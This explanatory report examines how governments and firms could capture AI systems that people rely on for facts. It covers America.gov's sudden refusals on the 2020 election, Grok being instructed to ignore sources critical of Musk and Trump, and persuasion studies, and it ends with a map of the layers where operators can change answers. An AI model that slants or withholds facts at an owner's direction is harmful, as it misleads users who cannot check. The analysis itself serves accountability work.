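# Keeping authoritative AI truth sources independent of governments and firms

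## What it means to rely on an AI system for facts, and to capture one

An AI truth source is an AI system that people or institutions rely on for facts, acting on its answers without checking them. Whether a system qualifies depends mostly on how it is used. A chatbot is a truth source when someone asks it whether a war photograph is real and reposts the photograph because of the reply, but not when someone asks it to shorten an email. Every such system has an operator, the firm or public body that runs it and can change it. Anyone with power over the operator, such as a government, an owner or a large customer, therefore has a possible way to change what many people accept as fact. Versions of this problem have arisen with statistical offices, central banks, financial benchmarks and auditors, and their history is most of the evidence available to designers of independent AI systems.

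### The America.gov answers

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the US federal government and its services. According to the site, the chatbot draws on official government sources. It runs on two commercial models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. Reporters immediately asked it about matters on which Trump disputes the record. Weissert (2026) and two Associated Press colleagues collected the first replies in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. The chatbot answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome of the 2020 election, that the Constitution bars electing anyone president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions.

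The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked again about the 2020 election, the site replied that it could not answer "political questions." It gave the same reply when asked whether Congress had impeached Trump and whether a jury had convicted him of felonies, both matters of public record. The next day, when the news agency AFP asked about fraud in 2020, the site replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." But the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Joe Biden, and cited the official consumer price record against it, as AFP also reported in The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

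The White House promised in a single sentence that America.gov "will continue to be updated" with accurate and reliable federal information. It gave that reply on launch day, after a CNN fact-checker asked for comment, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The wording could equally describe an ordered change or routine maintenance.

It is not publicly known who ordered the change, if anyone did. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story attributed it to the White House, while AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), a report for Axios, provides the most useful evidence. At about 9:15 a.m. on September 30, the chatbot refused to answer Lotz. A colleague in Arkansas who asked the same question got the electoral vote count, 306 to 232 for Biden.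 By late afternoon, Lotz was getting straight answers again. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, suggested some innocent causes. The question may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that chance determines whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently, and some users may have received stored answers, which the site can reuse for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, accepted that chance might explain the difference but said the guardrails could also be biasing answers toward what the president or his party wants. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond to Axios's questions about the guardrails.

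Nesting's explanations account well for Wednesday's scattered results. They fit Tuesday less well, when several newsrooms got direct answers at launch and refusals began during the ceremony. This is an inference from a few dozen screenshots at most, and even if the change was deliberate, a nervous member of staff could have made it without an order from the top.

### What counts as capture

Capture means steering a source's answers or silences to serve a government, owner or funder rather than its users. If a health ministry points out a wrong dosage and the operator fixes it, the ministry has steered the answer, but users benefit, so this is not capture. A model that flatters its owner without anyone having arranged it is also not captured, though the flattery is still a fault. The America.gov refusals are consistent with capture, but the public record supports only a suspicion because nobody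 has proven that the refusals were steered.

Most wrong answers are unintended errors. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put false claims from the internet to several chatbots and logged 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models mistook an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair cabin window for a real photograph. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), the marketing scholar Cameron Martel explains that breaking news is especially hard because a model has no existing body of text about what is happening now. During the 2026 Middle East conflict, users on X tagged Grok under war footage to ask whether it was genuine. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes some replies that missed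 manipulated material and others that were right and cited professional fact-checkers. Such errors tend to affect all sides and to diminish as reporting accumulates.

Unintended bias is harder to tell from capture because it produces slant, a systematic difference in how a source treats comparable claims, people or parties. Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked models to pick candidates in nearly 500 American races, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of them, and OpenAI's GPT leaned the other way. With web access switched off, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so much of the lean seems to come from what it looks up. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, invisible to users, in some of Grok's requests. The lean is capture if somebody at xAI picked conservative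 sources in order to help Republicans, but bias if a search tool simply surfaced them. The 92 percent figure would be the same in either case, and outsiders could not discover the motive by questioning Grok further.

The definition includes silences because anyone steering the system takes less risk by having it refuse than by having it give false answers. A newspaper can print a false answer beside the official record the next morning. A refusal offers nothing to check, and every operator has respectable reasons to decline some subjects. But a refusal can still change beliefs. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people headlines with verdicts from an early ChatGPT model. Belief in true headlines fell when the model wrongly labelled them false, and belief in false headlines rose when it gave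 an "unsure" verdict. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports a similar pattern with more recent systems, where wrong and inconclusive verdicts both significantly changed trust in news. An "unsure" verdict is not quite the same as a flat refusal to discuss elections, so applying these results to America.gov is only a reasonable guess.

Legal independence is the independence that statutes, charters and contracts give a source. Actual independence is how independent the source is in practice, which shows in whom the authorities dismiss, what the source publishes and what its operator changes under pressure.

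### How an answer is produced

Outsiders could not determine what happened at America.gov because the answer to a question such as "Who won the 2020 election?" passes through several stages before a user sees it, and a change at almost any stage can produce the same sentence.

An AI model's answers depend first on its training data. A developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next in a passage. Nearly all serious text about the 2020 US presidential election reports that Biden won, so a model trained on that text will tend to say so when asked. Whoever selects the text decides what the model can learn from it, and events after the collection date are missing.

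Before post-training, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer teaches it how to answer and what to decline, first by showing it examples of good replies and then by rewarding outputs that human raters or a grading model prefer. The model also learns a rough boundary between factual and "political" questions at this stage. If the raters lean one way on where that boundary lies, the model probably will too.

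Next, the operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it places before every conversation and that users usually never see. The instructions are in ordinary language, so an employee can edit them in minutes without retraining the model. In 2025, for example, xAI's changes to Grok's instructions altered its political replies. One line telling the model to avoid past elections would be enough to produce the refusals of September 30. When Axios asked the America.gov chatbot about its guardrails, it replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

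Many systems also use retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The choice of documents shapes the answer, often for the better. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that supplying curated evidence improved the verdicts of 15 models tested on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. This dependence on documents can also work against users, because a chatbot that draws only on official pages will change its answers when officials change the pages, even if nobody touches the AI. America.gov could contradict Trump on inflation because the Bureau of Labor Statistics still publishes a price series that contradicts him.

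Output filters come last. These separate checks can block a drafted reply and replace it with a stock sentence. To the user, this looks the same as a refusal by the model.

The model picks each word partly at random from likely candidates, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers, and a single screenshot proves very little. Different organizations also control different stages. At America.gov, Google and xAI did the training and post-training, while the government presumably controls the system prompt, the retrieval and the filters. Federal purchasing rules that demand "truth-seeking" models also affect the developers' work.

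NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested AI products on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The test does not show whether chatbots would resist manipulation by their own operators, who can edit every stage of the system, whereas a foreign propagandist can only add text to the web.

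### How far people rely on such systems

The best evidence on reliance comes from X, where a user can type "@grok is this true?" under any post and get a public reply, usually within about a minute. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted every English-language fact-checking request that X users made to Grok and to the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. According to the news site Indicator, which covered the study, "is this true?" was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

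To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0 percent of the time. The gap between bots and humans was statistically significant, but versions of Grok accessed through its API did better than the bot on X, and their agreement did not differ significantly from that among the humans. A September 2026 revision of the study, with two more authors, narrows the gap further. According to the summary by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*, the revision counts 1,555,275 requests and finds that on 188 posts Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, against 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers themselves. On this measure, the bot is about as good a substitute for a fact-checker as a second fact-checker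 would be. Anyone who wants to prove a source slanted will have to rely on the same measure, and the fact-checkers' frequent disagreement makes it less reliable.

The two bots also differed from each other, agreeing on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated and giving opposite verdicts on 13.6 percent. Glauser describes an early version of the study, which found that the bots rated as true between 21 and 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced correction system, had judged misleading.

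In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, but not to verdicts they knew came from Perplexity. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Because Grok's owner, Musk, had campaigned for Trump in 2024, these ratings are some evidence that Grok did not simply repeat his politics in 2025.

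In Wack and Warren's data on 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without mentioning any evidence. Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts displayed a Community Note that could serve as a second opinion, so users who wanted to verify Grok's answer generally had to look for evidence themselves.

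It is easy to overstate how much people rely on Grok for facts. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a sample of 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. They found that 76.8 percent of users had called on Grok only once, 17.8 percent of requests sought verification, and the replies mostly reached small audiences. Wack and Warren classed roughly a quarter of the queries they studied as rhetorical, including some meant to mock the poster.

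The Reuters Institute at Oxford polled almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its Digital News Report (2026) and found that 10 percent had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent called chatbots their main source. The Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) gives 14 percent for South Korea and 4 percent for Britain, the lowest of any country. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the same survey that 20 percent of the public trusts news from chatbots, while 37 percent trust most news in general. Trust in chatbot news was 44 percent among people who use chatbots for news and 17 percent among those who do not. A single survey cannot show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or use builds trust.

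The Decoder also emphasizes that only 4 percent of respondents often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Most respondents do not get news from chatbots at all, so this figure is a poor measure of how often chatbot news users check sources. It is more revealing that a third of those users ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak. In such places people turn to chatbots because they distrust the local press, and the government probably has the strongest reason to want to influence the answers.

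Within countries, too, AI systems carry more authority with some groups than with others. *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two experiments in the United States and Britain, based on the news of 2020 and 2022. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false stories more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and often gave more weight to the outlet's reputation. Both experiments predate today's chatbots, so the difference between the groups may have changed.

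### What a captured source could achieve

The case for worry rests on how persuasive these systems have become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

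AI's advantage apparently comes from the quantity of information it supplies, and people use a truth source to get information. AI wrote replies of 294 words on average, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell to zero. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that models from four leading developers were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least.

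In all of these experiments, the AI argued a case in a conversation devoted to one topic. A captured truth source would more likely work quietly, through an occasional sentence or omission, and the experiments did not measure that. Its brevity would probably make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI held to human length and speed moved opinion 4.2 points less than AI writing freely, though still about as much as the coached debaters did.

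In an experiment on 60 British policy issues, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion on every issue, whereas a plain label did little. Disclosure helps only if the operator is willing to provide it, and an operator taking part in capture would not be.

This evidence does not establish whether a captured source could quietly change opinions that people already hold. Influencing what they believe about a particular fact is probably easier. Someone who asks whether a video is real, or whether an election was stolen, has no settled view or is looking for one, and the fact-check experiment by Renault and colleagues suggests that a single answer can shift belief then. No published experiment has yet tested a source that is accurate on nearly everything but biased on one or two questions, which is presumably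 what a careful government or owner would want.

Some uses do not depend on persuasion. The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, will let people complete federal forms and applications, including enrollment in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone they do not qualify, that person may never apply.

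## How official statistics have been captured, and the order in which it happened

The capture of official statistics is much better documented than the America.gov answers, because judges, international lenders and hired investigators have examined several cases and worked out who asked for what, and when. People also act on a price index or a deficit figure much as they act on a chatbot's verdict, without being able to redo the work. Argentina's case is the longest of the four covered here, and parts of it reopened in 2026.

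### Argentina

INDEC, Argentina's national statistics institute, calculates the consumer price index from prices that its staff collect in shops. The law keeps the shops' names secret. According to the complaint behind a later criminal case, a senior trade official named Guillermo Moreno ordered the index's director, Graciela Bevacqua, to name the shops so that he could "visit" them. The newspaper La Voz reported before the trial that Bevacqua refused, citing the secrecy law, and that Moreno replaced her with Beatriz Paglieri.

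The judges who convicted Moreno dated his abuse of office from about Easter 2006 to January 2007. During those months he pressed INDEC officials for protected data and for changes in how they calculated the index. GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week* dates the start of the public dispute to January 2007, when INDEC staff objected to the change of director. The pressure had therefore gone on for roughly nine months before the dispute became public.

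Days after the presidential election of October 2007, the government sacked another four INDEC employees for alleged "disloyalty," GlobalCapital reported. INDEC put inflation for 2007 at 8.5 percent, while a group of its displaced experts put it at 22 percent, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). In *Índice del alegato fiscal* (2024), the outline of their closing argument, state prosecutors Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz charged that the official price releases from January to August 2007 were false documents.

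The government had a financial motive as well as a political one. Interest on part of its debt rose with official inflation, so a low index saved the government money at the bondholders' expense. In later years the official rate was often less than half of private economists' estimates, as Miller reported in *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (2026).

The government did not start punishing the private estimators until 2011. From February it imposed fines of 500,000 pesos, about $125,000, according to a letter of protest from the American Statistical Association. It used a truth-in-advertising law from the last military dictatorship. Officials wrote to consultancies that their supposed errors could confuse shoppers about prices. Emerging Markets' *ARGENTINA* lists Bevacqua, by then an independent estimator, among the targets. The government fined Orlando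 Ferreres's consultancy in July for estimating inflation at around 25 percent while INDEC reported a single-digit rate, according to Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies*. The government may have waited four years because people only gradually came to use private figures in place of the official index, but no government document confirms this.

Many households had stopped taking the index at face value. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, studied how Argentines formed expectations between 2007 and 2015. People still used the official figure, but they treated it as having a known bias and adjusted for it. They could do so because unofficial figures, including indexes built from online prices, were available for comparison.

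Foreign institutions were slow to act. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply it with accurate data. It found Argentina in breach of that duty in July 2011, four and a half years after Bevacqua lost her job, and issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012. On February 1, 2013, the IMF (2013) censured Argentina and gave it until September 29 to fix its inflation and GDP figures. That deadline passed, and nothing decisive happened until the opposition won the presidency in late 2015.

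The new government suspended the discredited index and put Jorge Todesca in charge of INDEC. Moreno had fined Todesca's consultancy, among others, and the newspaper El Cronista reported that appeal courts had annulled the fines. Bevacqua returned in December 2015 as technical director but lost the post on February 16, 2016, according to LatinNews. Both she and Todesca said the cause was that she wanted eight months to rebuild the index and he wanted to publish sooner. In radio interviews that El Cronista reported, Bevacqua conceded that she had not met "the expectations of political timing." INDEC published a new index that June. On November 9, eleven months after the change of government, the IMF (2016) lifted the censure. The repair met the IMF's standard, but it depended on an election, and even the reformers pushed out their best-known statistician when the work took longer than was politically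 acceptable.

The criminal case took far longer. In August 2024 a court sentenced Moreno to three years and barred him from public office for six, according to MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024). In 2025 an appeal court upheld the suspended sentence for abuse of authority and destroying public records. It refused the prosecutors' request to add a conviction for falsifying public documents, according to La Voz. Judges have found that Moreno pressed for secret data and new methods, but have not convicted anyone of forging the published index. The verdict may still lapse. In September 2026 the appeal court rejected another challenge by prosecutors, and the trial court must now decide whether the case came too late, according to MDZ's *Casación rechazó un recurso fiscal*.

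INDEC is in dispute again, this time under a government from the opposite political side. Its current consumer price index is based on a 2004 survey of household spending. INDEC had announced that on February 10, 2026, it would switch to a version based on a 2017–18 survey, which had been ready for more than a year, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). On February 2 the head of INDEC, Marco Lavagna, resigned, and the government postponed the new index. Luis Caputo, the economy minister, said he and President Javier Milei wanted no change "until the process of disinflation has been consolidated." Five market sources told Miller that the new formula would probably have shown at least slightly higher inflation.

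The discrepancy is much smaller than in 2007. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports an estimate by the consultancy Qualy that the new method would put cumulative inflation since December 2023 at 344.3 percent, 15.5 points above the official figure. The resulting price level would be only about 3.6 percent higher, whereas in 2007 the displaced staff's estimate implied a gap of about 12 percent in a single year. Miller also found that official inflation now broadly agrees with independent forecasts. Still, Caputo justified the delay by the state of the government's own policy, not by any fault in the new index, and that comes close to the definition of capture.

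In late September Milei went further and dismissed INDEC's seasonally adjusted activity data, which showed a 2.9 percent fall in July. He said in an interview that the official figures "measure badly," according to Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026). Ámbito's *INDEC* reports that a day or two later his spokesman accepted that INDEC's methods needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was near.

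### Greece

Argentina's government replaced staff to get a false number, while the Greek state prosecuted the man who corrected numbers that were already false.

Greek deficit figures had been unreliable for years. In 2004 Greece raised its reported deficit for 2003 from 1.7 percent of GDP to 4.6 percent. In the spring of 2009 it told the European Union to expect a deficit of 3.7 percent for that year. After an election in October, the new government raised the figure to 12.5 percent. The European Commission investigated and reported in January 2010 that Greek authorities had deliberately misreported data, and that political pressure and the electoral calendar had affected the quality of fiscal statistics. The statistics office was then a department of the finance ministry, so the people measuring the deficit worked for the ministry responsible for it.

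In 2010 parliament replaced the office with ELSTAT, a new authority legally independent of the ministry. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF for two decades, took charge that August. In November ELSTAT reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4 percent of GDP, partly because it counted the losses of state-owned companies that earlier figures had left out. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the number without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek data, and has continued to accept the figures from Georgiou's time in office.

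In 2011 a member of ELSTAT's own board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. In 2013 they charged him and two colleagues with causing the state a loss they put at €171 billion, an offence that could carry a life sentence. According to the accusation, the inflated deficit had justified the austerity that came with Greece's international bailout. But Greece had agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office and six months before he published the figure.

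Judicial panels repeatedly recommended dropping the main charge against Georgiou, but higher prosecutors kept reviving it until it was dropped in 2019. In 2017 a court convicted him on a lesser charge and gave him a suspended two-year sentence for sending the deficit figure to Eurostat without first putting it to a vote of ELSTAT's board. Under the European code for statistics offices, the head of the office decides such matters alone. A board vote would also have given political appointees a way to change the figure. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair hearing because its top court had given no reasons for refusing to refer the question to the EU's court. Georgiou also lost a civil case for "simple slander," a Greek offence that can cover true statements, after he defended his figures against the earlier ones.

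ELSTAT had legal independence throughout these years, and no government managed to change the 2009 figure. But any statistician who watched the case learned that officials had faced few consequences for misreporting a deficit, while Georgiou had spent more than a decade in court for correcting it. The prosecutions continued under governments of different parties, so they must have had causes beyond a single minister's hostility, perhaps a lasting public demand for someone to blame.

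### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The World Bank, an international lender owned by its member governments, published Doing Business every year from 2003. The report scored and ranked countries on how easily a firm could do things such as start up, get credit and pay taxes. Governments campaigned on their rank, and some paid the bank for advice on how to improve it. The bank paused the series in August 2020 after staff reported irregularities. That December, an internal review found improper changes to data on China in the 2018 edition, and on Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

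The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the bank's board and published its findings in September 2021. In the fall of 2017, the draft of Doing Business 2018 ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had already complained to the bank's leaders about the country's rank, and the bank was trying to persuade its members, including China, to contribute more capital. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the Doing Business team to explore changes to the method, including ways of adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have been hard to defend in public. WilmerHale found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, and her adviser Simeon Djankov pressed the team to look for specific data points to change instead. The team raised China's scores on starting a business, legal rights in credit and paying taxes, and the published report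 ranked China 78th.

According to WilmerHale, the pressure on the 2020 edition came mainly from Djankov. Jordan was about to lead the list of most improved countries, and the team altered data so that Saudi Arabia, a valued client and partner of the bank, came first. Many staff told the investigators they had complied because they feared retaliation.

Georgieva, who had become head of the IMF in 2019, denied that she had pressured anyone. The IMF's board reviewed the evidence and found in October 2021 that it did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. The data changes are well established, but who was responsible for the Chinese ones remains in dispute. The World Bank ended the series on September 16, 2021, and launched a replacement with a different design in 2024.

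The people at the bank who wanted a different result were already the team's superiors, so they did not need to dismiss anyone or attack the rankings. Changing a few small scores in a formula with dozens of inputs was enough to move the rank, and each change could pass for a judgment call about how to read a Chinese regulation. Nobody outside the bank caught the changes for almost three years, and it was staff who finally reported them internally.

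### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The American case involved political pressure, but nobody has shown that anyone falsified a figure. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. BLS routinely revises its figures as late survey responses arrive, but rarely by this much. President Trump wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him look bad, offered no evidence, and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that afternoon. By her account in Conversable Economist, she learned of it from a reporter's email and then found the termination letter in her inbox.

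McEntarfer could not have done what Trump accused her of. The commissioner plays no part in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025). She was also not an obvious partisan. The Senate confirmed her in January 2024 with 86 votes, including that of JD Vance, now Trump's vice president, as EPI's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* (2025) points out. A loyal successor would have no part in producing the estimates either, and so could not simply enter a better number. Commissioners influence the statistics more slowly, through appointments, priorities and methods, so any damage from the dismissal would probably show up there first.

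Trump's first choice to replace her was E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised BLS. Some Republicans objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination on September 30, 2025. A career deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau for the year after the dismissal. In May 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined BLS in 2015. The Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2026) reported that when senators asked him at his hearing whether he had ever believed the agency was faking data, he said he had not. The Senate confirmed him by 51 to 47 on August 7, in a single vote on dozens of nominees, and he took office on August 11, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026).

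The best evidence that the staff did not give in to political pressure is what BLS published in the meantime. It reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation after the war with Iran (Mutikani, 2026, Reuters). Hours before the Senate voted on Matsumoto, BLS again lowered its job figures for May and June, by the largest amount since the revisions that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. Shortages of money and staff have so far done more visible harm to the data than politics has. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change of method and that BLS will announce it in advance with the supporting research. This promise is useful because outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

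Publicity probably helped stop Antoni. The American Statistical Association counted 86 news outlets that covered the firing within four days, and thought the coverage likely played a part. Earlier American cases had no such protection. In 2005 Larry Greenfeld, the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, lost his post after he refused to alter a summary of survey results on traffic stops to suit political appointees. The association could find only about eight articles on it. Greenfeld's superiors wanted to change a finding, which is closer to capture than anything yet shown at BLS, but few people follow traffic-stop surveys and markets do not move on them. Someone who wanted to steer an AI truth source would also have reason to start with a subject that few people follow, because the change would attract less attention.

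### The steps, and their counterparts in an AI system

Five steps recur in these cases. The table lists each step next to what an AI operator, or a government with power over the operator, could do to similar effect.

| Step | In official statistics | Counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Discredit the figures | Trump called the July 2025 jobs report rigged. Milei said in 2026 that INDEC's indicators measure badly. | An owner or official publicly calls a well-supported answer biased and demands a correction. |
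| Replace people | Argentina removed Bevacqua in 2007. Trump fired McEntarfer in 2025. | The operator replaces the staff who write the rules for answering, or a government switches to another developer's model. |
| Change methods | INDEC recalculated its index, and the World Bank team edited China's scores. In 2026 Argentina shelved a planned update. | The operator edits the system prompt, the retrieval sources or the post-training, or holds back an update. |
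| Close the data | Moreno destroyed public records, according to the courts. | The source starts to decline questions. The operator hides its instructions, deletes old versions or ends researchers' access. |
| Punish rival estimates | Argentina fined private estimators. Greece prosecuted Georgiou for correcting the deficit. | The operator sues or bans people who test the system, or a government penalises competing systems. |

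The order varied. Argentina first pressed staff in private, then replaced them, changed the methods and, four years later, fined private firms that published competing estimates. Trump attacked the figures and removed the commissioner in one afternoon, and has gone no further. At the World Bank, managers interfered directly with the data. Greece punished its chief statistician after he had corrected the figures. Four cases are too few to support a rule, and cases where staff quietly complied would be missing because they never came to light.

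Outsiders could see the pressure when the people who wanted a different number had no direct authority over the method. In Argentina and the United States, those people attacked the figures or removed staff. At the World Bank, they were already in charge, so they just asked. Most AI operators are in the World Bank's position, because an owner who dislikes an answer employs the people who can change it. A designer who relies on a public attack or a dismissal as a warning may therefore never get one.

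It also takes fewer people to change an AI system's answers than to change a statistic. Collectors, analysts and a director all work on a price index, and any of them may refuse, as Bevacqua did, but one willing employee is enough to change a system prompt. AI may reduce the number of people in statistics offices too. McEntarfer recalls a member of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, telling her that they wanted to fire her statisticians and "replace them with the AI." Whether or not the AI could have done the work, this would have removed most of the people in a position to object.

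The largest difference between official statistics and AI systems is in what the public sees. A statistical agency publishes one number for everyone, on a date it announces in advance. Argentines could compare 8.5 percent with 22 percent and argue about the difference, and in February 2026 everyone could see that the promised index had not appeared. An AI system gives millions of private answers that vary with the wording and with chance, and nobody expects a particular answer on a particular day. A user who gets a slanted answer usually doesn't know what others were told. Cavallo and colleagues found that Argentine households adjusted for the bias in official figures. AI users would find this much harder, because they would need a rough idea of the size and direction of the bias, and a slanted system might be wrong on only a few subjects.

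Outsiders can check AI more easily than official statistics in one respect, because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times. If the operator has kept last year's model and its instructions, an investigator can question that version too, whereas nobody outside INDEC could go back and collect the shop prices of March 2007 again.

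## Finding where a government or firm can change an AI system's answers

Because just a few people can change an AI system's answers, anyone who designs or judges such a system needs a list of every component that can change an answer, the people who can alter each component, and the traces they would leave.

### Drawing the map

The easiest way to start is with one question that somebody powerful would like answered differently, such as whether crime rose last year. The assessor follows the question through the system and records, for each component it passes through, who can edit the component, who can order that person to edit it, how long the fastest past change took, what that change cost, and what an outsider would have seen. Change logs are better evidence for this than written policies because people can bypass a policy, as someone did in May 2025 when they changed Grok's instructions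 without going through xAI's review process.

What outsiders would notice if someone changed the system is the hardest part to judge without a test. One way to test it is to make a harmless change in a private copy of the system and ask testers to find it without telling them where it is.

The table gives typical values for a large commercial chatbot. The times and costs are rough estimates.

| Layer | Who can change it | Speed and cost | What an outsider would see |
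|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's engineers | Minutes, almost free | Different answers, with no visible cause unless the operator publishes its prompts |
| Retrieval sources | The operator, and whoever owns the pages | Minutes to days, cheap | Different citations, if the system displays them |
| Output filters | The operator or a contractor | Minutes to hours, cheap | The same stock refusal again and again |
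| Choice of model | The operator, within its contracts | Hours to weeks, moderate | Changes in style and ability on many subjects at once |
| Post-training | The model's developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Days to months, from thousands of dollars to millions | Perhaps a new version number, and shifts on related questions |
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who publishes on the web in bulk | Months, and many millions for a large new model | Very little, except that answers may differ between languages |

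A product's name doesn't reliably show which model it uses. In October 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the rival company Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Someone trying to test Grok may actually be testing Claude, so the map should record which model answers which requests.

Some systems also remember a user's earlier conversations. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test with 160 ChatGPT users in five states, just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each asked the same questions with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small shift that nobody suggests OpenAI intended. But an operator that wanted to treat groups of users differently could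 use memory to do so, and a tester with a fresh account would miss it.

### How xAI changed Grok

Grok is the best-documented case of a firm changing its own system's answers, partly because the changes repeatedly went wrong in public. In February 2025, Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without approval.

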